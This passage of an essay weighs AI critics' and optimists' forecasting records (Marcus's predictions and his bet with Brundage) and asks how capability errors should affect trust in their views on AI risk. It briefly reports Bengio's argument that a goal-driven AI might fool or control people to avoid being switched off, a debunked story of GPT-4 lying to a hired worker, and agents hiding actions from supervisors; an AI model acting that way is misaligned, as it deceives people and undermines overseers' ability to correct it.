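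The recommendation has held up well as engineering advice. A proof fails if a single essential step is wrong, just as one illegal move spoils a solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Even if only one line in a million were wrong, 17 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes. Lean rejects invalid steps, so Claude could try many approaches and keep whatever passed. Neuroskeptic describes how this lets a model prove smaller results, called lemmas, and use them to prove larger ones. Lean's checking also let other mathematicians trust the result within a day, long before anyone could have read the proof.

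But Lean and mathlib had existed for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As with AlphaProof, something still had to find the difficult steps, in this case Alpöge and a neural network. Models can also find new mathematics without a checker. Claude's August result preceded the Lean version, and GPT-5.5 Pro wrote its disproofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

Marcus deserves credit for foreseeing how useful symbolic tools would be to networks. But attaching a checker to a network doesn't confirm his older theory that networks need built-in rules and variables to generalize, just as a mathematician's use of the proof checker Lean doesn't show that mathematicians can't reason without it. The Riemann proof counts against the expectation that the networks themselves couldn't find deep, valid and unfamiliar arguments.

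### Where nothing checks the answer

Marcus's doubts about other fields have held up better. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more with mathematics than elsewhere, and progress since fits that prediction. Reasoning models learn from answers that a program can check, but no program can check in seconds whether a drug will work or a business plan is sound.

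Neuroskeptic similarly argues that physicists may benefit quickly from models, because getting the mathematics right is a large part of their work. Biologists and neuroscientists usually need data rather than proofs. Data never provide complete certainty, so a model can't discard its bad ideas as easily as Claude could with Lean. This argument is based on how these sciences work, not on measurements of what models can do in them. It gives a reason to expect slower progress, but doesn't show that progress will stop.

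The other long-standing complaint that remains true is that models make confident errors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

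Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 18 wrong answers to the other 30 questions, while a model with Gemini 4 Argon's rate would give about one. A model can lower its rate just by declining to answer more often, so a low rate doesn't mean it knows more. Guessing is still a common defect, but such large differences between similar systems suggest that it depends heavily on how developers train them, which counts against calling it "ineradicable".

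## How the dated forecasts and bets came out

Among the well-known critics, only Gary Marcus has dated his forecasts. He has published lists of predictions for particular years, scored them himself and bet money on AI's progress, so his record is the longest that anyone can check. Chomsky and his co-authors called the models' defects ineradicable but gave no date by which to test that claim, and Bender and Koller gave none for the claims in their octopus thought experiment.

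Marcus's most famous forecast, made in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", set no deadline. In his newsletter post *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he writes that comments from industry insiders in late 2024 seemed to confirm his view that "pure scaling" would run out. That claim is narrower than the essay's title, and it has some support, since developers came to rely less on size alone. But the methods they turned to are also deep learning, and they led to the mathematical proofs of 2026. Developers may have neared the limits of pure scaling, but deep learning as a whole kept improving.

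### Seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception because of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced that December. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also scored them at Marcus's request. He compared each prediction with its opposite and gave it a score from 0 to 1 based on which described 2024 better.

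| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were about 20, from more than 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Moats looked weak, but the leading companies stayed the same |
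| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Models still made up facts |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies everywhere were trying to use AI |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | The chipmaker Nvidia's profits were huge |

The total score is 3.25 out of 7, though Habryka thought 4 would also be defensible. Marcus called the scoring uncharitable. His objection was right about the profits forecast, because he had meant the companies that build models, not the company that sells them chips.

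He also deserves some credit on GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76 percent chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025, and it didn't. This is probably the best evidence of foresight in his record, because he disagreed with an explicit market forecast. But his main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer. Some readers thought reasoning models were overrated, but that view has held up poorly. Half a point seems fair. With full credit for profits, his total is about 4.7.

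Marcus would have avoided some of the argument if he had predicted "at least 7" models, which would have been correct. Adoption is harder to score, because nobody can tell in December whether a company will keep using something it adopted in June. One reader cited surveys in which the use of AI at work was growing by 38 to 145 percent a year, but adoption could grow that fast from a low base and still be modest.

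In a review of his older forecasts, Marcus concedes some errors. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, and admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He also concedes that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared. He claims some successes too, including a December 2022 warning that people would die in incidents linked to chatbots, which he says came true the next year.

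### Seventeen confident predictions for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He later counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That is a good score, but the predictions were cautious. Nine of the 17 were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, meagre profits or weak American regulation. Most of the others were that something dramatic wouldn't happen, such as AI replacing a tenth of the workforce within a year. Several also overlapped. Unreliable models will probably also hallucinate, make mistakes in reasoning and be poor agents, so those four predictions were likely to come true together.

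Some of the predictions were much easier to get right than others because of how Marcus worded them.

| Prediction for 2025 | What would have made it wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody will reach artificial general intelligence | Wide agreement that a machine can match people at nearly everything |
| Hallucinations will "continue to haunt" generative AI | Models that almost never make up facts |
| Companies' use of AI in finished systems will stay "tentative" | Hard to say |
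| No single system will solve more than four of ten listed tasks | One system that passes five of them |

Anyone who made the first prediction in any year since the 1950s would have been right. The second would remain true even after a great deal of progress, because even the leading models that guess least still make up some facts.

The prediction about ten tasks was riskier. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked it correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass a reading task but could not pass four of the ten.

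Marcus did worse with a medium-confidence forecast that 2025 "could well be" the year major AI companies' valuations began to fall. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he admitted that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

He also predicted, with medium confidence, that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent. According to Grande AI Hub (2026), he has since called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" and counted it as neurosymbolic. His evidence was leaked source code, including a file with 3,167 lines of conventional programming and 486 branch points. The label is accurate if it covers any system that combines a neural network with explicit rules. But every agent is a model inside a software loop, so under that definition the prediction was almost certain to come true once agents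 became popular.

### The bubble in 2026

For 2026, Marcus predicted that general intelligence would not arrive that year or the next, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", that there would be more work on neurosymbolic AI, and that a backlash would make AI an issue in the midterm elections. He also expected these predictions to do worse than the last set, because the field had become more open-minded. With a few weeks of the year left, no system is widely accepted as a general intelligence. Nobody agreed in advance how to measure "very little product" or "more work".

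Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but he added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction very hard to refute. Oracle fits it well, having lost about 61 percent of its value since he used the phrase "peak bubble" in September 2025. But on November 16, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have "finally popped", which suggests that the peak came in 2026.

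Anthropic went public and became a company worth about $1.5 trillion, although Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that the sale failed to reverse a weeks-long slide in technology stocks. By December 4, according to Fortune, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above the offer price. Marcus may still be right about the bubble. But forecasts about investors reveal little about whether networks can reason, because a company can lose money even on a model that proves theorems.

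### 2,218 claims without a human judge

Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes a much larger exercise that scored 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Claude gave the main verdicts, using its own judgment and storing no evidence for individual claims. ChatGPT ran a more cautious check, comparing 164 themes with AI companies' documentation, but no person verified the results.

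In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, Goldblatt reports that Claude rated 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41 percent of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt thinks Marcus's specific technical criticisms are good. Marcus did worst on the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, and repeated it more often as the evidence against it grew.

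That pattern is plausible, but the overall percentage means very little. One of the "supported" claims, "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand," isn't a forecast, yet it counts as much as a claim about the future of deep learning. The method is also circular, as Goldblatt concedes. If Marcus is right that language models are unreliable, a language model's verdict that he is right is weak evidence.

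### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has long looked for opponents willing to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. On December 30, 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

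At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of success is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. Marcus could sensibly take the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, and both men warn readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

A panel of judges will decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The systems can be adapted somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems are not allowed.

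| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Open; models still make many mistakes with images |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Perhaps already possible in 2025, according to Taylor |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no made-up facts | Open; models still make up facts |
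| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Plausible, except perhaps for "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Open, and partly a matter of taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open, and partly a matter of taste |
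| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Arguable |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Likely |

The evidence on legal briefs and code is mostly anecdotal. *AI #170*, a 2026 newsletter, mentions a lawyer who had found models useless because of hallucinations but changed their mind after using GPT-5.5 Pro. It also describes Google's claim that its agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan investigated the claim and found that it had some truth to it but was mostly publicity. The prompt may have been thousands of lines long, which a non-expert would be unlikely to write.

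The Riemann proof is relevant to the last two tasks. It shows that a model can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, but the bet requires a model to convert 20 papers out of 20 successfully, from different areas of mathematics. The proof may not qualify as a discovery either, because the bet requires "little or no human involvement" and Marcus stressed Alpöge's guidance when he wrote about the proof. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and GPT-5.5 Pro later reproduced the disproof without a mathematician's guidance, but the judges might not consider that result Nobel-calibre.

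Books and screenplays are probably Brundage's biggest problem. If AI falls short of both a Pulitzer and an Oscar, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, including obituaries without a single made-up fact. *Hurtling through 2026* set a much easier test, forecasting that AI could probably turn a one-paragraph prompt into a two-hour visual novel (a story told as a simple computer game) about as good as the trashiest ones people buy.

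Marcus therefore still looks like the favourite. The 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance, although that figure is undated and may be old. Forecasters on the same site gave AI a 99 percent chance of passing the novel-reading task before 2030 and a 90 percent chance of passing the proof-conversion task. These forecasts are consistent, since AI could manage many of the tasks and Marcus could still win.

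Scott Alexander argued early on that Brundage had agreed to terms too favorable to Marcus, in a passage reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage*. He said Marcus's public statements sounded as if AI did nothing like thinking, yet Marcus could win the bet even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026, as long as it hadn't also written a great book. AI has since made something close to such a discovery in mathematics. If Marcus wins, he will have been right about the ten tasks, but that won't support his broader doubts about whether networks can reason.

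### The optimists' missed dates

Several AI optimists also forecast badly, judged by the same rules. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage.

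Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't directly test his forecast. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if a network read scans better, because radiologists do other work too. The Ledger graded a claim about jobs, which is easier to check than the original claim about skill. A stricter test would have compared radiologists with the networks of 2021.

Executives' forecasts for 2025 also failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. In March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false "in the relevant sense", since lines of code are a poor measure of who did the programming. Brundage thought AI might well become dangerous enough that year to cause a very serious incident,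 a prediction Taylor considers likely false.

A few optimists were right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, had bet that a machine would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google model did so with 35 points out of 42. Of the Ledger's five settled forecasts, only this one came true. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year, which was roughly right.

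By 2026, forecasts about mathematics more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but it released hundreds of significant results in October 2026. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### How much the scores reveal about calibration

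Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Marcus gave levels of confidence without numbers, so nobody can check his calibration exactly. He got 16 of 17 predictions right, or about 94 percent, which fits "high confidence". But someone making 17 independent predictions, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, would still get at least 16 right about one time in eight. Marcus's predictions overlapped, which makes his score even weaker evidence of good calibration.

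How much a miss should count also depends on the probability the forecaster gave. The AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a well-calibrated person who says 60 percent is wrong four times in ten, and an OpenAI model solved one the following September. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching general intelligence by the end of 2026, and a single miss is enough to discredit a forecast made with that much certainty.

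These forecasts are not a fair sample. Marcus chose which questions to answer, and the Ledger includes only the most attention-grabbing predictions. Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect AI to be impressive soon, so a list of such forecasts will make optimists look worse than they are. Comparing Marcus with the executives is also uneven, because he mostly predicted that things would stay the same, while they mostly predicted change. Chomsky and Bender made hardly any dated forecasts, so we can't infer from Marcus's results how well linguists or cognitive scientists in general would have done.

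## Should the failed capability verdicts lower the weight of these experts' views on AI risk?

Unlike forecasts whose deadlines have passed, opinions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can't yet be checked. Many people in this dispute hold such opinions, and they disagree widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years was above 10 percent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Emily Bender thinks such numbers are fantasy. Some of Bender's claims about what models can do were wrong. Whether that is a reason to trust Bender less on risk depends on what Bender's view of risk is based on, and the answer differs from one expert to another.

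### What the experts say about risk

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a meeting on AI by asking participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, describe such estimates as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They think talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had wrongly matched his driver's licence to a picture of a thief.

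They also distrust the people who give the warnings. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, they allow that some who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere, but say that others are just running the con. In their view, the warnings help to sell the technology by making it look powerful. This may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain Jacob Coxon well. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It also doesn't fit Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who has no AI to sell. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) lists her among the signatories of a letter about the dangers of superintelligence.

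Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, is fascinated by the models but also rejects the extinction scenario. She gave several reasons in June 2023, when Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed the speakers in a public debate on the subject in Toronto. AI systems have no desires of their own, she said, and they won't soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. She added that society has many layers of institutions that protect it from sudden shocks. She found it plausible only that people would deliberately use AI to do harm, and she doubted that even this could destroy humanity. She herself worries about misplaced trust. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she recalls that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned decades ago that people would treat such programs as human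 and give up control to them, and she thinks all his worries still apply.

Steven Pinker's reassurance depends little on what current models can do. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that stories about machines taking over confuse intelligence with motivation, since a system can be very good at solving problems without wanting power. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was on Mitchell's side in Toronto, made a similar point about primates, telling Griffiths that baboons and chimpanzees have hierarchies while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody.

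Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, argued the opposite side and doesn't think a machine would need such a desire. A system with any goal has to keep running long enough to achieve it. To keep running, it may need to control its environment, including the people who could switch it off, and it might control them by pleasing or fooling them. The two sides disagree mainly on this point, and results on grammar tests or mathematics problems don't settle it.

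Gary Marcus is worried about language models partly because he thinks poorly of them. He told Hoffmann that nobody can instruct a model not to lie, or not to discriminate by race or sex, and expect it to follow the instruction reliably. This technical fault becomes a moral one when the model lies or discriminates. Such a system can do damage without being clever if somebody puts it in charge of something.

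Geoffrey Hinton had more faith in neural networks than almost anyone and is now one of the best-known people warning about them. LeCun, an old friend, told Griffiths that Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away until early 2023, when he decided it might be only about 20. Hinton began to worry about consequences that had not bothered him before. That spring, he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction.

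### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter went through a similar change. In 2022 he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing.

Douglas Hofstadter learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. He saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't rival people, but the goal seemed so far away that he didn't worry about it. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to write poetry. By 2023 he thought AI might eclipse humanity soon, though he couldn't say whether that meant five years or 20. He thought it "certainly conceivable" that the machines would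 destroy us. If they didn't, he thought they would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

Hofstadter reached this conclusion while keeping his theory of meaning. He had long held that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words, which tracked nothing, whereas ChatGPT's words mostly tracked real things. He still found nonsense in its output, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails for *n* = 1. But the nonsense was becoming rarer, and he took that as a reason to change his verdict.

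Gwern published excerpts from the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He notes that many people had cited Hofstadter as an authority while Hofstadter was dismissing the models, so his reversal deserved some attention too. He adds that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Some years before ChatGPT, Hofstadter told about 20 Google engineers at a meeting that he was "terrified". His fear was therefore older than his change of mind about language models. That change mainly made the danger seem closer.

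The interview is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because Hofstadter mostly describes a feeling rather than making an argument, and much of his distress is about people seeming small and flawed by comparison, rather than about AI killing them. But it is good evidence that his earlier calm depended entirely on his expectation of slow progress, and that he lost it when that expectation failed. Mitchell was at the same Google meeting and has watched the same progress since, but she has other reasons to stay calm and isn't afraid of extinction.

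### The argument for discounting

The case for giving the critics less weight goes roughly like this:

1. Some experts think AI poses little danger because they think the models can't do very much.
2. The models turned out to be able to do many of the things these experts said they couldn't.
3. Those experts' views on danger have therefore lost some of their support.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, makes this kind of argument. It says that their picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has hardly changed since, and that they admit they don't use the technology.

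The conclusion follows if the first premise is true of the expert in question, and it is partly true of Bender and Hanna. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on which the researcher David Krueger had said that the danger comes from agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that agents are "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software, so they take random actions in the world. If agents did act at random, nobody would need to worry about one pursuing a plan. But agents that can finish a day's programming work are not acting at random, so this part of Bender's case should carry much less weight.

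Other arguments in the episode don't depend on the models being weak. Hanna doubted that a more intelligent being must dominate a less intelligent one, and Bender pointed out that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out". That is a fair objection to equating intelligence with power. But the example is a poor one for reassuring people, because it also shows that something can be deadly without being intelligent or wanting anything.

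| Expert | Reason for the view of risk | Does it depend on doubting the models' abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Agents only produce text and act at random | Yes |
| Bender and Hanna | Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms | No |
| Mitchell | AI won't soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people | Yes |
| Mitchell | Institutions make society resilient | Partly, since stronger AI could be a bigger shock |
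| Pinker | Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power | No |
| Marcus | Models don't reliably follow instructions | Yes, but here doubt is a reason to worry |
| Hofstadter, before his change of mind | Human-level AI is centuries away | Almost entirely |

Discounting the sceptics doesn't always make AI look more dangerous. Marcus also told Hoffmann that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning, a claim that has held up poorly. Trusting him less because of that would mean taking his warnings about disobedient models a little less seriously, which would probably be a mistake because, of all his complaints, the one about confident errors has held up best.

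People can also be calm about extinction without thinking the models are weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Franzen, a technology journalist, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people than of AI killing everyone. The failed predictions about grammar and reasoning don't count against either view.

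### What the critics may still know

Someone who was badly wrong about capability may still be right about risk, because the two questions call for partly different knowledge. A model's ability to prove a theorem next year depends mostly on computing power and training methods. The risk that people will misuse it, trust it too much or lose control of it also depends on institutions, companies' incentives and how people respond to machines that talk.

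Some of the harms don't require general intelligence. The face-matching software that led to Williams's arrest did harm because it was wrong and the police believed it. In 2023 another false match led Detroit police to hold Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours. Bender and Hanna would be right about these cases even if models could do everything a person can. But the cases can't show that larger dangers are imaginary. The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction is about where attention should go, and it could be true even if the danger is real.

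Cognitive scientists also know a good deal about how readily people see a mind behind fluent text. Mitchell told Griffiths about a widely reported story in which GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being a machine. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't use the web, and that a person had suggested hiring someone and had typed everything in. It helps to have someone check such stories, because people who fear AI and people who want to sell it both have reasons to repeat them.

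The same habit can mislead in the other direction. Mitchell told Riley that people use humanlike words such as "devious" and "scheming" for AI systems and that politicians base policy on those words. She may be right about the words, but an agent that hides what it is doing from its supervisors is a problem for them whether or not it has what a psychologist would call an intention.

Critics who wrongly predicted that models would never pass a test can still be very good at spotting what is wrong with it, and designing tests is probably their most useful skill. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes a network that was good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. In another example, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, and five of the last batch are rather small.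 The answer is 190 whatever their size, but several models did much worse on such problems once researchers added irrelevant details of this kind. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to rule out such false successes and failures. Safety tests need the same care, since a model might behave well in one for a reason that won't apply anywhere else.

Mitchell adds that the way people picture AI affects how they regulate it. Lawmakers who see it as a tool may treat it like a medical device, while those who see it as an agent that may go rogue are more likely to limit the computing power used to train it. This is a reason to include people who study minds in the discussion, though it doesn't show which picture is correct.

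### How large should the discount be?

A small calculation helps. Suppose a judge is either reliable or unreliable, and at first the odds are even. A reliable judge gets a question about capability wrong with probability 0.3, and an unreliable one with probability 0.8. The judge then makes an error. By Bayes' rule,

P(reliable | error) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

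One error has reduced the chance that the judge is reliable about capability from 50 to about 27 percent. Suppose there is a probability *s* that judging risk depends on the same skill, and that otherwise the judge's chance of being reliable about risk stays at 50 percent. The overall chance that the judge is reliable about risk is then *s* × 27% + (1 − *s*) × 50%. If *s* is one half, it falls only to 39 percent.

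A reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and the judge says there won't be one. A reliable judge is right about this 90 percent of the time, and an unreliable one is right 50 percent of the time.

| Chance that one skill governs both judgments (*s*) | Chance that the judge is reliable about risk | Reader's estimate of a catastrophe after hearing the judge |
|---|---|---|
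| No error yet | 50% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 45% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 39% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 27% | 6.7% |

Before the error, the judge's reassurance would have lowered the reader's estimate from 10 to 4.5 percent. After the error, the reader trusts the judge less, so the same reassurance lowers the estimate by less. If the reader thinks the judge would say "no danger" regardless of the facts, the estimate stays at 10 percent. It should rise above 10 percent only if the reader believes the judge is more likely to say "no danger" when there is danger than when there isn't.

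A reader might still end up more worried than before, because if powerful AI is more dangerous than weak AI, the models' successes are evidence of danger no matter who failed to predict them. Hofstadter grew more worried because of what the machines could do, not because of anybody's track record. A reader can easily count the same successes twice, once against the critics and again as evidence of danger, without noticing that only the second use can raise the estimate of the risk above its starting point.

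Nobody knows the real value of *s*. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records) made forecasts about AI and other threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

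This means that a reader who listened only to the most accurate forecasters would not have been noticeably more or less worried. Accuracy may still be a useful guide to risk, because nobody knows which of the beliefs about risk were right. The questions were also a rather crude test of skill. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, so forecasters could do well by predicting no change.

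On the AI questions alone, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off. According to Longterm Wiki, they had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that then occurred, while experts had given 24.6 percent.

### The same rule for optimists and alarmists

If one error counts against Bender, a similar error must also count against people with other views of risk, such as LeCun. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, he and a co-author said that no amount of training on language alone could bring a system close to human intelligence. In June 2023 he told Griffiths that language models of the current type would disappear within five years. About 18 months remain, but this looks unlikely to happen.

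LeCun's case is unusual because his argument for staying calm depended on a forecast. He called such models "intrinsically unsafe", but said he wasn't worried because he expected safer designs to replace them before AI reached human level. Anyone who accepts his first claim but no longer believes his forecast should become more worried.

The alarmists have also been wrong. In the same series of interviews, the physicist Max Tegmark said that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, and called the matter "very imminent". Two years later, superhuman intelligence had not arrived. Tegmark was reporting other people's expectations, so his error is smaller than if he had made the forecast himself, but he used those expectations to argue for urgency. In the calculation above, a judge's warning of catastrophe raises the reader's estimate from 10 to about 21 percent.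 If the judge has made one error and *s* is 100 percent, the same warning raises it only to about 15 percent.

Hinton was wrong about radiologists, but he was right for decades, against most of his field, that neural networks would work. With the same numbers, one hit and one miss put the chance that he is reliable at about 57 percent, slightly higher than the starting estimate. The result depends on a judgment about how to count his record, since a reader could give the radiologist error more weight or count the decades of being right as several hits.

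Bengio's concern depends less on timing. He told Griffiths that he didn't know when superhuman AI would come, and that he would be worried even if it were 20 years away, because governments had already taken decades to do little about climate change. Failed forecasts therefore give little reason to discount his view, but few successful ones could support it.
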